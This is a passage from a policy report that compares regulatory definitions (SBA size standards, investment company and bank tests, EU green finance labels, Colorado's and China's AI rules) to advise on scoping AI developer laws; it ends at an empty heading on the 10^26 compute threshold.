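In August 2026 the SBA also proposed a larger change of its own, which would replace nearly 1,000 size categories with 338 and raise many of the limits. The limit for semiconductor manufacturers, for example, would rise from 1,250 to 2,800 employees. The SBA (2026) expects over 110,000 more firms to count as small as a result. It has extended the deadline for comments to 20 November (SmallGovCon, *Comment Period on Proposed Size Standards and Methodology Extended*, 2026).

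### Letting competitors challenge a claim

Firms certify their own size when they bid for government contracts reserved for small businesses. Under the eCFR's *What are the penalties for misrepresentation of size status?*, submitting such a bid counts as a deliberate certification, and an authorised official must sign the page that states the firm's size. If a firm wins the contract by wilfully misrepresenting its size, the law presumes that the government has lost everything it spent on the contract. The government can also bar the firm from future contracts and bring criminal charges. Unintentional errors may be excused, depending partly on how clear the requirement was and how quickly the firm corrected its mistake.

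Bidders for the same contract can help the SBA find false claims to be small by filing a protest under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Who may initiate a size protest or request a formal size determination?* (2013). They generally have five business days to do so. The SBA then sends the accused firm the protest and a form to complete, which the firm must return within three working days unless the SBA grants more time, according to the eCFR. A firm that loses cannot certify itself as small again under the same or a lower limit until the SBA recertifies it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Size Representations and Protests*.

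Competitors have a reason to read AI safety filings, although the general public has little. A laboratory that pays for audits would like its rivals to pay for them too, and its engineers may be able to tell that a new model took a large training run. This would be difficult to prove, because a rival can estimate a company's headcount far more easily than the computing power it used in someone else's data centre. A protest would therefore have to start an inquiry in which the accused firm hands over its figures, as it does at the SBA. Three days should be enough for a developer to report its training compute if the law already requires it to keep a record.

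Large laboratories might use protests to harass small ones, so a regulator would need a way to dismiss weak complaints quickly. An AI law could also adapt the SBA's presumption about losses by tying the penalty for an undeclared training run to the cost of the run.

### Two tests joined by "or"

Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, which regulates mutual funds and similar companies, a company is an investment company if it meets either of two main tests, unless an exception applies. The first covers a company that is, or "holds itself out" as being, engaged primarily in the business of investing in securities, so a company can bring itself under the Act by what it tells the public. The second applies regardless of how a company describes itself. It covers a company in the business of owning or holding securities if its "investment securities" exceed 40% of its total assets, excluding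 cash and government securities.

Suppose a company has $100 million in assets, including $20 million in cash and government bonds and $35 million in minority stakes in other firms. Its ratio is 35 out of 80, or about 44%, so it fails the test. If it sells $10 million of those stakes and buys government bonds, the ratio falls to 25 out of 70, or about 36%. Selling the stakes is an easy way to get below the line, but it does leave the company with fewer of the assets that the Act is concerned with. The laboratory that merged with a wholesaler, by contrast, would be training as many models as before.

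A fixed percentage also covers companies that nobody would call funds, so the Act lets a company show that its main business is something else. Since the *Tonopah Mining* decision of 1947, the SEC has considered a company's history, public statements, assets and income, and how its officers spend their time. National Presto, which made pressure cookers, held most of its assets in securities when the SEC sued it in 2002. A federal appeals court ruled for the company in 2007, largely because investors would see it as a manufacturer.

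A young biotechnology company that has invested several years' funding in corporate bonds may own little else, so it would look like a fund under the asset test. In 2003 the SEC adopted a rule for such research companies that considers, among other things, whether research makes up a substantial share of their expenses. An AI laboratory that has not yet sold anything is in the same position, and its spending is a better guide to its business than its revenue or assets.

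An AI law could also join two tests with "or". It could cover a company either under the presumption based on what the company tells investors or because its training exceeds a set amount. Meta and Safe Superintelligence could then both fall under the law because of their training, even if they never used the word "developer".

### Two tests joined by "and"

Banking law had the opposite problem, because its definition required two activities. The Bank Holding Company Act restricts who can own a bank, partly to keep banking separate from other businesses. From 1970, it defined a bank as an institution that made commercial loans and took deposits that customers had a legal right to withdraw on demand. Ordinary banks did both, but an institution that gave up either one was no longer a bank under the Act, even if it kept its bank charter and federal deposit insurance.

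In 1980 Gulf & Western, a conglomerate that owned Paramount Pictures, bought a small California bank and got rid of its commercial loans. Other companies did the same, and banking groups used the method to expand into other states. By the mid-1980s regulators had received hundreds of applications to set up these "nonbank banks". A company that mainly wanted to take deposits and lend to consumers lost little by giving up business lending.

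The Federal Reserve tried to close the gap in 1984 by interpreting both parts of the definition more broadly. It treated NOW accounts as demand deposits. These accounts pay interest, and people use them much like current accounts. Banks could legally require notice before withdrawals from them, but hardly ever did. The Federal Reserve also treated buying commercial paper, a form of short-term company debt, as commercial lending. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1986, in *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial Corp.*, because it went beyond the words of the statute.

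In the Competitive Equality Banking Act of 1987, Congress extended the definition of a bank to any bank with federal deposit insurance, whatever services it offered. The new definition was harder to avoid, since few banks could attract depositors without insurance. But Congress let existing nonbank banks keep their status, with limits on their growth, and exempted industrial loan companies, a type of lender chartered mostly in Utah. Walmart applied to open one in 2005 and withdrew the application in 2007 after strong opposition.

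An AI law could easily contain the same "and", for example by covering companies that train a frontier model and offer it to the public. A laboratory could avoid such a law by using the model only for its own research. It could also train the model in one company and release it through another, unless the law counted affiliates together. Legislators should therefore check how easily a firm could stop meeting each part of a definition. A well-funded laboratory might manage without public release for a year or two, whereas giving up training would mean leaving the business.

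They should also decide who can correct the definition. Seven years passed between Gulf & Western's purchase and the 1987 Act. If the training compute of leading models kept doubling every six months, it would grow about 16,000-fold in that time, so an AI regulator would need more freedom to update the definition than the Federal Reserve had.

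## How green finance moved from chosen labels to measured shares

An industry code puts a whole company in one class according to its largest line of business. For green investment, the European Union has tried classifying individual activities, such as running a wind farm, and measuring how much of a company's business they make up. It calls this system the EU Taxonomy. At about the same time, a separate EU law in effect let fund managers choose their own categories. Managers soon dropped many of the categories they had chosen, and the EU now plans to replace them with new ones that require a minimum share of a fund's investments to meet set criteria.

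### Disclosure rules that turned into labels

Since March 2021, the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) has required firms that manage other people's money to disclose how they take account of environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Article 6 applies to every fund. Article 8 adds duties for funds that promote environmental or social characteristics, and Article 9 adds more for funds whose objective is sustainable investment. The articles were meant only to determine how much a fund had to disclose, and each manager worked out which ones applied to its funds.

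Managers and investors soon treated the article numbers as grades, with Article 8 as "light green" and Article 9 as "dark green". A better grade could bring in money. In the second quarter of 2022, investors withdrew €30.3 billion from light green funds and put €5.9 billion into dark green ones, according to *713 Funds Alter SFDR Status in Just Three Months* by Morningstar, a fund research firm. Morningstar found that 696 funds moved up that quarter, 652 of them from Article 6 to Article 8, while 16 moved down. At least some of the upgrades reflected real changes, because some managers had added binding ESG criteria or rewritten the fund's whole strategy.

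The SFDR's weak point was its definition of a sustainable investment. The investment had to contribute to an environmental or social objective without significantly harming another, and the company had to be well governed, but the law set no minimum contribution. If a company earned 20% of its revenue from solar panels, one fund manager could defensibly count the whole holding as sustainable, and another could defensibly count only a fifth of it.

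### The downgrades of late 2022

In July 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, said that an Article 9 fund should hold only sustainable investments, apart from assets such as cash and hedges. From 1 January 2023, detailed disclosure rules required managers to report in standard templates. Kenway, in *Passives’ Article 9 market share shrinks in Q4 shake-up*, links the downgrades to that deadline. Morningstar's *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q3 2023* points to a clarification from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national market regulators. The two explanations are compatible, since the clarifications raised the standard and the templates would have shown which funds fell short.

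In the last quarter of 2022, managers moved 307 funds from Article 9 (dark green) to Article 8 (light green). These funds held €175 billion, or 40% of Article 9 assets, according to Morningstar's *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q4 2022* (2023). (A later Morningstar article, *ESG Fund Downgrade Accelerates*, puts the value at €170.1 billion.) Managers had made only 41 such downgrades the quarter before, according to Morningstar figures cited by the fund industry association EFAMA. By spring 2023 the downgrades had nearly stopped. Morningstar's *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q1 2023* (2023) counted about a dozen more since its January review, along with over 260 upgrades from Article 6 to Article 8, so managers still wanted the light green label.

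A manager could downgrade a fund without selling any shares, and some did so out of caution because nobody could tell them what a sustainable investment was. The downgrades therefore don't show that 40% of the dark green money had been falsely labelled. In April 2023 the Commission confirmed that managers had to make that assessment themselves. It also said that funds tracking certain EU climate benchmarks automatically qualified for Article 9, although managers had just downgraded a number of such funds. A fund could therefore go from dark green in September to light green in December and be eligible for dark green again by May, all with the same portfolio.

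### Comparing the label with the holdings

Funds publish their holdings, so outsiders can check a green claim against what the fund owns. Some research finds little connection between the two. Kim and Yoon (2023) found that US mutual funds that had signed the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment held shares with no better ESG scores than other funds did, which is discouraging for any rule that relies on a list of signatories. Cooper, Gulen and Rau (2005) found that funds that took the name of a fashionable investment style attracted unusually large amounts of new money, even if their holdings stayed the same.

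Both results come from *Do Mutual Funds Dress their Greens?*, a paper by Andrikogiannopoulou, Papakonstantinou and colleagues on whether funds' published holdings are reliable. A US fund's public holdings show what it owned on the last day of each fiscal quarter. A manager could buy shares with high ESG scores just before that day and sell them just after, a practice the paper calls green dressing.

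Outsiders can't see those trades, but they can see the fund's daily returns. Andrikogiannopoulou and colleagues calculated the daily returns each published portfolio would have earned over the previous month. They estimated how green the portfolio was from how closely those returns followed groups of shares sorted by ESG score, then did the same with the fund's actual returns. If the published portfolio regularly seemed greener than the real one, the fund had probably been green dressing.

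They studied US funds that invest in American shares, from January 2016 to June 2020, and found this pattern in about 15% of them. Almost no funds showed the reverse. The result was similar when they used the month after the disclosure date. Shares with high ESG scores gained an abnormal 0.156% in the three days before disclosure dates and lost 0.135% in the three days after, as one would expect if funds were buying and then selling. Green dressing was more common among funds that advertised a commitment to ESG. Investors gave the funds that green dressed about as much new money as they gave to funds that held green shares all along.

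The method infers trades from returns, so it is better at estimating how common green dressing is than at proving that a particular fund did it. The data also cover American funds from before the SFDR, so the 15% figure can't be applied to Article 9 funds. But the results show that a measured figure can mislead when firms know the measurement date in advance.

### Classing activities

The EU Taxonomy, which became law in 2020, classifies economic activities, rather than whole companies, as green. It lists activities and sets criteria for each. A listed activity is "eligible", and it is "aligned" if it also passes three tests.

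First, the activity must contribute substantially to one of six environmental objectives: limiting climate change, adapting to it, protecting water, moving to a circular economy, preventing pollution, and protecting ecosystems. The Commission publishes technical criteria for this, often with a numerical threshold. Second, the activity must do no significant harm to the other five objectives, and there are criteria for this too. Third, the company must meet minimum safeguards on matters such as human rights and labour standards.

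The company then adds up its aligned activities and reports them as a share of three totals. Turnover shows what it sells now. Capital expenditure (capex) shows what it is building or buying for the future. Operating expenditure (opex) is defined narrowly and covers mainly research, maintenance and similar costs that the company does not record as investment.

An imaginary energy company has a turnover of €1,000 million. Its wind farms pass all three tests. Its hydroelectric plant helps to limit climate change but blocks migrating fish, so it fails the second test. Its old gas plants emit 360 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which is too much to pass the first test. The company also owns a chain of appliance shops, which the Taxonomy doesn't list.

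| Activity | Turnover (€m) | Capex (€m) | Opex (€m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farms | 300 | 240 | 20 | Aligned |
| Hydroelectric plant | 100 | 20 | 10 | Eligible, not aligned |
| Gas plants | 400 | 40 | 50 | Eligible, not aligned |
| Appliance shops | 200 | 100 | 20 | Not eligible |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | |

The company is 30% aligned by turnover (300 out of 1,000), 60% by capex (240 out of 400) and 20% by opex (20 out of 100). If it failed the minimum safeguards, all three figures would fall to zero. An industry code would classify it as a gas power company, because gas is its largest segment, and would not show that most of its investment goes into wind.

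Reporting a share also gives the company less reason to manipulate its accounts than a 50% cutoff does. Moving €10 million of sales from gas to wind in its accounts would raise its aligned turnover only from 30% to 31%, which seems too small a gain to justify the effort. The incentive returns when another rule attaches a consequence to a particular percentage, as the EU's rules for funds now do.

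### Conditions for using a green name

ESMA's *Guidelines on funds’ names using ESG or sustainability-related terms* (2024) still let managers pick an SFDR article but put conditions on the words in a fund's name. The guidelines applied to new funds from 21 November 2024 and to existing ones from 21 May 2025.

A fund with such a name must use at least 80% of its investments to serve the environmental or social aims it has set itself. JD Supra reports that ESMA had also planned to require at least 50% in sustainable investments, but dropped the idea. The fund therefore still defines what counts toward the 80%, and one with undemanding aims could reach it easily.

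The list of companies that the fund may not hold is stricter, because it comes from EU benchmark rules that the fund can't change. According to CMS's *ESMA releases Final Report on Guidelines for fund names*, the full list applies to funds with environmental words in their names, including "ESG". It excludes companies that earn at least 1% of their revenue from coal, 10% from oil, 50% from gas fuels or 50% from high-emission electricity. Funds with only social, governance or "transition" words in their names can use a shorter list, which covers controversial weapons, tobacco and serious breaches of international standards.

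The low percentage limits catch firms that industry codes miss. A conglomerate with 3% of its revenue from coal would never count as a coal company by its largest segment, but an "ESG" fund can't hold it. However, unrelated revenue can keep a firm under a limit without reducing its emissions. The invented energy company's gas plants bring in 40% of its revenue, so the fund can hold it. If it had no appliance shops, the same plants would bring in 50% (400 out of 800) and the fund would have to sell.

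Some managers whose funds failed the conditions sold their shares in oil and gas companies to keep "ESG" in the name, while many others dropped the word or picked a softer one. Either response stops the fund from misleading buyers, but only selling the shares changes what the fund invests in, so a count of renamed funds can't measure the guidelines' effect on portfolios.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

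On 20 November 2025, the Commission proposed to replace the Article 8 and 9 system with three categories that would in effect be proper labels. Fund managers had by then used the existing disclosure rules as labels for more than four years. Ashurst's *SFDR 2.0* lists the categories as ESG Basics, Transition and Sustainable. Each would have its own list of exclusions and require at least 70% of a fund's investments to fit the category's strategy.

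Member state governments discussed the proposal in eight working-party meetings of the Council of the EU between December 2025 and June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026). Their changes included an exemption for certain funds sold only to professional investors (Morrison Foerster, 2026). They also would give new funds at most three years to reach the 70%.

Negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament reached a deal on 19 November 2026, which the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement to simplify transparency rules for sustainable financial products* (2026) confirmed the next day. Renew Europe's *Green finance reform* (2026), from the political group of Parliament's lead negotiator, calls the new rules "simpler but tougher". The deal keeps the three categories. Sustainability Online's *EU reaches agreement on new sustainability disclosure rules for financial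 products* (2026) says the transition category covers companies and projects that are not yet sustainable but are on a credible path. Haberler's *AB, finansal ürünler için üç sürdürülebilirlik kategorisinde anlaştı* (2026) reports that the 70% minimum remains and that the rules will apply two years after official publication. Both institutions must still formally adopt the text, so Articles 8 and 9 will probably remain in use until about the end of 2028.

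The EU has been cutting back the Taxonomy. Since the start of 2026, companies have been able to skip assessing activities that together make up less than 10% of turnover, capex or opex. The Taxonomy was also part of a wider deal in December 2025, which IPE describes as significantly scaling back three sustainability laws. In late November 2026, the Commission adopted simpler criteria for the activities. Business Quarter's *European Commission simplifies sustainable investment criteria* (2026) reports that the new criteria affect manufacturing, construction and waste management, among others.

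### Cost, missing data and politics

Cost was the main reason for these cuts. A company with forty activities has to check each of them against several sets of criteria and keep the evidence, even if it ends up reporting a share of only 2%. The 10% exemption makes sense for green finance, where small activities have little effect on the total. It would work badly for AI because a company as large as Amazon could train a frontier model for well under 10% of its yearly spending.

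Missing data is harder to fix. A fund can't calculate its aligned share until the companies it holds have published theirs, but the EU made managers categorise their funds before that data existed. Managers had to start in March 2021, and the first large companies only reported aligned shares in 2023. Many companies will never have to report them. Under the December 2025 deal, the EU's company reporting law will apply only to firms above 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, according to LMA's *Redrawing Lines in the Sustainability Debate*. A small firm that makes only wind turbine parts could therefore be exempt, and a fund that counts only published figures would record it as 0% green. Defenders of the narrower law reply that such firms can report voluntarily, and that those with good figures have a strong incentive to do so.

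The Taxonomy's critics also argue that its criteria are political decisions presented as science. The best evidence is the Commission's 2022 decision to include some gas and nuclear power. New gas plants can qualify with direct emissions below 270 grams per kilowatt-hour if they replace dirtier plants and meet other conditions, while the general limit for electricity is 100 grams over the whole life cycle. In July 2022, 278 members of the European Parliament voted to block the decision, short of the 353 needed. Austria then challenged it in the EU's General Court, which dismissed the case in September 2025.

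The revision of the SFDR led to a similar dispute over oil. In June, *EU countries want oil exploration to be classed as green investment* (Gros, 2026) reported that changes sought by member states could put oil giants such as TotalEnergies into sustainable funds. In September, the Parliament's economic committee backed a version with more conditions. A company expanding its fossil fuel business could count as "transition" if at least 20% of its capex was Taxonomy-aligned, it invested more in aligned activities than in the expansion, and it planned to cut emissions from its own operations and energy purchases.

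Eurosif (2026), an association for sustainable investment, objected that a company could pass with isolated green projects. An oil company with €400 million in capex could indeed meet both spending conditions while spending €80 million on wind farms and €79 million on new oil fields. Eurosif wanted the test to cover the company's whole strategy and require a credible transition plan. Such a test would be harder to game, but it would also bring back some of the discretion that made Article 9 unreliable.

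Published criteria let people see the political choices in a definition, though they don't remove them. Anyone who thinks the 270-gram limit is too generous can find it and campaign against it. Companies also have to report their gas and nuclear activities separately, so investors who don't consider those activities green can subtract them. In 2021, by contrast, each fund manager decided these questions privately.

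### What an AI law could borrow

Like the Taxonomy, an AI law could start with a list of activities, such as training a foundation model, substantially modifying one, or releasing a model's parameters, and attach duties to each. Cursor would then have had a modifier's duties for Composer 2 and a trainer's duties once it began training from scratch. Nobody would need to decide whether it was an AI developer. Amazon's duties would cover its models but not its bookselling.

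Legislators should also collect figures before they set the criteria, and publish the criteria before anyone has to apply them. The SFDR asked managers to place themselves in a category more than a year before the detailed rules were ready, which caused much of the confusion of late 2022. An AI regulator could require firms to keep records of their training runs for a year before it fixed the threshold for heavier duties, so that it knew roughly how many firms each possible threshold would catch. The Taxonomy also lets the Commission revise technical criteria without reopening the main law, a freedom the Federal Reserve lacked when it tried to redefine a bank.

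Measuring shares works less well for AI law. Suppose one company spends €2 billion of its €100 billion budget on training models, and a small laboratory spends €200 million of its €250 million. The company's share is only 2%, compared with the laboratory's 80%, but it has spent ten times as much and could have the more dangerous model. A fund investor reasonably cares about the share, because each euro invested buys a part of everything the company does. But a model's risk to the public doesn't shrink because its maker has other businesses. An AI law should therefore measure the amount of the activity and ignore what proportion of the business it represents. A developer then couldn't avoid the law by combining with an unrelated business, such as appliance shops, to lower its share.

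The measurement should cover everything used over a whole period, such as a model's full training, because the study of green dressing suggests that firms will temporarily adjust their figures for a known date. Someone outside the firm also has to check the measurement. The EU requires auditors to review the sustainability reports of the companies it covers, and researchers can compare a fund's claims with its published holdings and daily returns. There are no comparable public records for training runs, so auditors or inspectors would need access to internal records.

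### The missing incentive

The biggest difference is that a fund usually wants the green label, while an AI developer may want to avoid a label that brings legal duties. Green finance can therefore count an activity as aligned only if the company can prove it. Companies with good figures report them because they get no credit otherwise. If an AI law covered only firms proven to train large models, a firm that reported nothing would escape it.

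Regulators should therefore reverse the default and cover any firm that trains models but can't or won't document how much training it did, until the firm shows that it falls below the threshold. If the duties were heavy, this would be harsh on small startups with poor records. A simplified method of estimating training would help, as would a clear exemption for firms whose total spending on computing is too small to cover a large training run.

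Two parts of the green finance record show how firms behave when they want to be outside a category. Oil and coal companies would rather not be on an exclusion list, and the EU holds them to low, fixed revenue limits that they can't interpret for themselves. In the downgrades of 2022, managers gave up a label within months of learning what it would require of them, even though it had been attracting money. Most could do so without changing what they owned. They lost some marketing value by leaving, but a developer that escaped a safety law might lose nothing. An AI law should therefore let developers leave its scope only by stopping the activity or doing less of it.

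## Defining developers by product in Colorado and China

Colorado and China both regulate AI firms by the products they offer. Colorado's law covers software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and China's covers services that generate text, images or other content for the public. Neither law uses computing power or revenue to define which firms it regulates, so a firm can avoid either one by withdrawing a product while it keeps training the same models.

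### Colorado's first definition

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, defined a developer as anyone doing business in the state who "develops or intentionally and substantially modifies" an AI system. This definition would have included a two-person firm selling a chess program. But nearly all of a developer's duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, which the act defined by the decisions people used them for.

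A system was high-risk if, once in use, it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision significantly affected whether, or on what terms, a person got education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could change the outcome. The same language model could therefore be high-risk at a bank that used it to score loan applications, but not at a museum that used it to answer questions about opening hours.

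A firm that changed someone else's system became a developer if the change was deliberate and created "any new reasonably foreseeable risk" of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of race, sex, age, disability or a similar trait. For example, an employer would probably have become a developer if it bought a program for ranking applicants and retrained it on records from years when the employer had hired mostly men. An employer that only changed the screen layout would not. Many cases in between would have been hard to judge, because a firm would have had to study the effects of its change to find out whether it was a developer. BSA (2024), a software trade group, proposed rewriting the test, with separate wording for systems that were not already high-risk. Similar bills in other states also covered firms that modified existing systems,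 according to MultiState.

Developers of high-risk systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, give deployers detailed documentation, and report discrimination risks to the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering them. These duties never took effect. The legislature moved the start date from February to June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, weeks before the new date, as Morrison Foerster (2026) recounts. Many people in the technology industry had warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. A firm that left the state would have escaped the definition entirely, but the act was replaced before anyone could see how many firms would leave.

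### What the 2026 law changed

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates "automated decision-making technology", and its definition of that term does not mention AI. The term means any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output, such as a score or a ranking, that helps someone make a decision about an individual. The technology is "covered" if it materially influences a consequential decision, which means that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. A scoring formula that a programmer wrote by hand in 1995 could qualify, so a vendor can't avoid the law by arguing that its product isn't AI. The legislature dropped legal services from the list of consequential decisions and narrowed housing to buying or leasing a home in Colorado.

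A firm can now become a developer in three ways. It can make or sell a covered tool, and a reseller counts even if it wrote none of the software. It can make a component that it designs, markets or contracts for use in a covered tool. Or it can turn a tool into a covered one by modifying it.

The test for modification is now based on purpose instead of risk. A change counts if it materially alters what the system is intended, advertised, configured or contracted to do. Adapting a customer service program to score prospective tenants would count. The employer that retrained its ranking program on skewed records would no longer become a developer, because the program still ranks applicants. Firms will find the new test easier to apply because they know what purpose they are selling a product for. But it misses changes that make a tool more discriminatory without giving it a new purpose.

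The act also lightens developers' duties, and no longer imposes a general duty of reasonable care on them. A developer must tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, training data and known limits, notify them of important updates, and keep records for three years. It must provide this information only for uses for which it marketed, configured, sold or otherwise arranged the tool. Firms that develop a tool solely for research or internal purposes are not developers. Colorado healthcare providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are largely exempt except when they make employment decisions, and so are firms that provide services to them. The companies behind a Colorado hospital's note-drafting program would therefore probably have no duties under this law.

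The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a pending lawsuit by xAI could delay it. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 a firm will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. For the first budget year, the Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That won't pay for much searching for firms that have decided the law doesn't apply to them. But anyone who loses out in a decision can ask the deployer for the name of the tool and its developer, so a rejected applicant could identify a developer the state didn't know about.

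### Three firms in Colorado

Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory with no product, would fall outside the law no matter how powerful its model became. A company that sold only a model for writing software, such as Cursor's Composer 2, would also fall outside it. A laboratory that used its own model to rank job applicants would be a deployer and would have to notify them, but the internal-use exclusion would keep it from being a developer.

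By contrast, a firm that wraps another company's model can count as a developer without having trained anything. An example would be a three-person startup that sends CVs to a large laboratory's model with some standing instructions and sells employers a ranked list. The laboratory is also a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted its model for such uses and had actual knowledge that the startup had built the model into a covered tool. This is mostly sensible for a law about discrimination, because the startup decides how the tool ranks people. But the "actual knowledge" condition gives laboratories a reason not to ask their customers what they are building.

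Renaming a dedicated product does little to take it outside the definition. If the startup called its ranked list an "applicant organiser", employers would still use the ranking to choose whom to interview, and the definition depends on that use. The startup could stop advertising the product for hiring, but it would then struggle to sell it to personnel departments.

A general chatbot is different because its maker can sell it without mentioning hiring. The law excludes a chatbot from the regulated technology if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable-use policy forbids using its output in them. The 2024 act had a similar exclusion, but a chatbot lost it once it became a substantial factor in a decision. Under the new law, if a manager pasted fifty CVs into a chatbot and asked for the best five, the company that made the chatbot could point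 to its policy and would have no duties under the law. The manager's employer might have none either. The exclusion requires that the chatbot not be "intended by a person" for such decisions, and it is unclear whether "a person" includes the manager. The attorney general can clarify this by rule.

Colorado has no enforcement record yet. The closest precedent is New York's earlier AI rule, which also covered hiring software. The "null compliance" that followed is a bad sign for Colorado's law, which relies on firms to judge whether a tool "materially influences" a decision.

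### China's filing system

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide content services to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface (API) that other firms' software can call. Organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) described this as an exclusion for research and internal applications.

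The Measures have a different purpose from Colorado's law. They prohibit discrimination and protect personal information, but the first duty they list is to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and they require providers to prevent content that incites subversion or separatism. The regulator is therefore mainly concerned with what the public will see.

Every provider must use lawfully obtained training data and handle complaints, among other duties. Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures do not define, must also carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Firms file through the internet regulator's local office, and the national office completes the filing. In Beijing, the average filing took two months after the city introduced individual guidance for firms, according to GMT8 Press' *The average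 duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The security assessment and the long wait make filing seem closer to applying for approval than to sending in a form.

Applications that directly use a model someone else has already filed, through an API or otherwise, only need to register with the local office. Once a product is live, the firm must display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently or on the product's details page. Users can therefore see whether a product claims to be in the system, which was impossible under New York's rule.

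The latest totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), dated 20 November, which also gives the additions since August. The earlier totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert.

| Total by | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
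| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

China recorded 446 new filings and 330 new registrations in 2025. In the first ten months of 2026, registrations overtook filings, 520 to 497, so a growing share of new entries comes from firms that build on other firms' models. The totals count services, not companies or models. Apple, for example, completed a filing in November to extend its Apple Intelligence features to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

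### The same three firms in China

A laboratory in Shanghai could train the most capable model in the country and use it for its own research for a year without filing anything. Its duties would begin when it offered a service to the public. The rules on training data would then apply to work it had already done, so a firm that plans to launch has a reason to follow them from the start. The Measures are less clear about a laboratory that only publishes a model's parameters for download. They count supply through an API as providing a service but don't mention publishing parameters.

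The rules cover a firm that wraps another company's model, usually through registration, but registration is for firms that call a filed model directly. If Cursor had offered Composer 2 to the Chinese public, it would probably have needed a full filing, because it had changed Kimi's parameters. Registration would have been enough if Cursor had just sent its users' requests to Kimi and Kimi was already on file. A firm that has fine-tuned a model therefore has a reason to deny it. Some firms may not know they need to do anything. 朱 and 吕 (2026), in *企业AI备案了吗？*, an article from the law firm Jincheng Tongda, write that companies often underestimate the question of whether they can launch a product as soon as they connect it to an outside model.

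Product categories also matter in China. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that generative products need two filings, one for the algorithm and one for the generative service, while purely traditional AI products need only the algorithm filing. To avoid the second filing, a shopping app might claim that a feature that writes product descriptions is part of its recommendation system. This wouldn't change the feature's legal position, because the Measures define generative AI by its ability to produce content, but officials might take longer to notice it.

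The newest category is a better test of relabelling. Since 15 July 2026, separate rules have applied to services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. A company might try to avoid these rules by calling its AI companion a "study partner". Of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October, the Cyberspace Administration of China listed only one as human-like and interactive. That may be because few companies were ready so soon after the rules began, or because some had filed their companions as ordinary assistants.

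China has an enforcement record, but it doesn't show how often firms relabel products. In April 2026 the regulator began a campaign against misuse of AI, and failure to file or register was first on its list of targets. By early July, officials had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That is more than six times the 2,200 entries in both registers at the end of October. But the campaign also covered weak content filters, missing labels on AI-generated content and deliberate corruption of training data. The regulator gave no separate figure for unfiled products, and many of the 14,000 may not have needed to file.

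The campaign also brought in companies that distribute other firms' products. Huawei added a check of generative AI filings to its app store review. App store reviewers can look at the product itself, so a developer can't avoid the check just by describing the product differently. Such checks cover only products distributed through a store. The regulator can have access blocked to foreign services that break the rules, a power that Colorado's attorney general doesn't have under the new law.

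### Where product categories fit

The strongest argument for defining developers by product is that many harms depend on how people use a system. A bank can discriminate with a formula small enough to run on a phone, which no compute threshold would catch. The Center for Data Innovation places Colorado's law in a separate layer from frontier AI laws because discrimination and misuse of data have little to do with how powerful a model is. Neither Colorado nor China set out to prevent a laboratory from training a dangerous model, so missing one would not make either law a failure.

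Product categories also meet several of the criteria for a scope rule. A firm knows what it plans to sell long before launch, and it has to tell its customers, who can then compare the product with what the firm tells the regulator. Regulators don't have to update the definitions each time training runs grow, though they do when firms invent new kinds of product, as China's rules for AI companions show. New kinds of product appear more slowly than compute doubles.

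General-purpose models are harder to classify because one chatbot can score tenants, write poems and find security holes. Colorado looks at what the maker marketed the chatbot for, so the maker can largely choose its own legal position. China puts everything that generates content for the public into one category, so a photo-editing feature on a phone can appear in the same register as the country's most capable model. The register does not show which of its 1,245 services could be dangerous. EU law avoids the problem by giving general-purpose models their own class, with a separate test for the riskiest.

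Both laws also exempt internal use. This does limited harm in Colorado, because a company that uses its own tool to reject applicants still has a deployer's duties towards them. In a frontier AI law, the same exemption would leave a serious gap, because someone could steal an unreleased model, or the model could cause damage while the company's own engineers were using it. Legislators could remove the exemption and require a filing for every powerful model, released or not. They would then be regulating an activity, as the EU Taxonomy does, and would still have to specify how much training is enough to count.

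## The 10^26 threshold and what training compute measures

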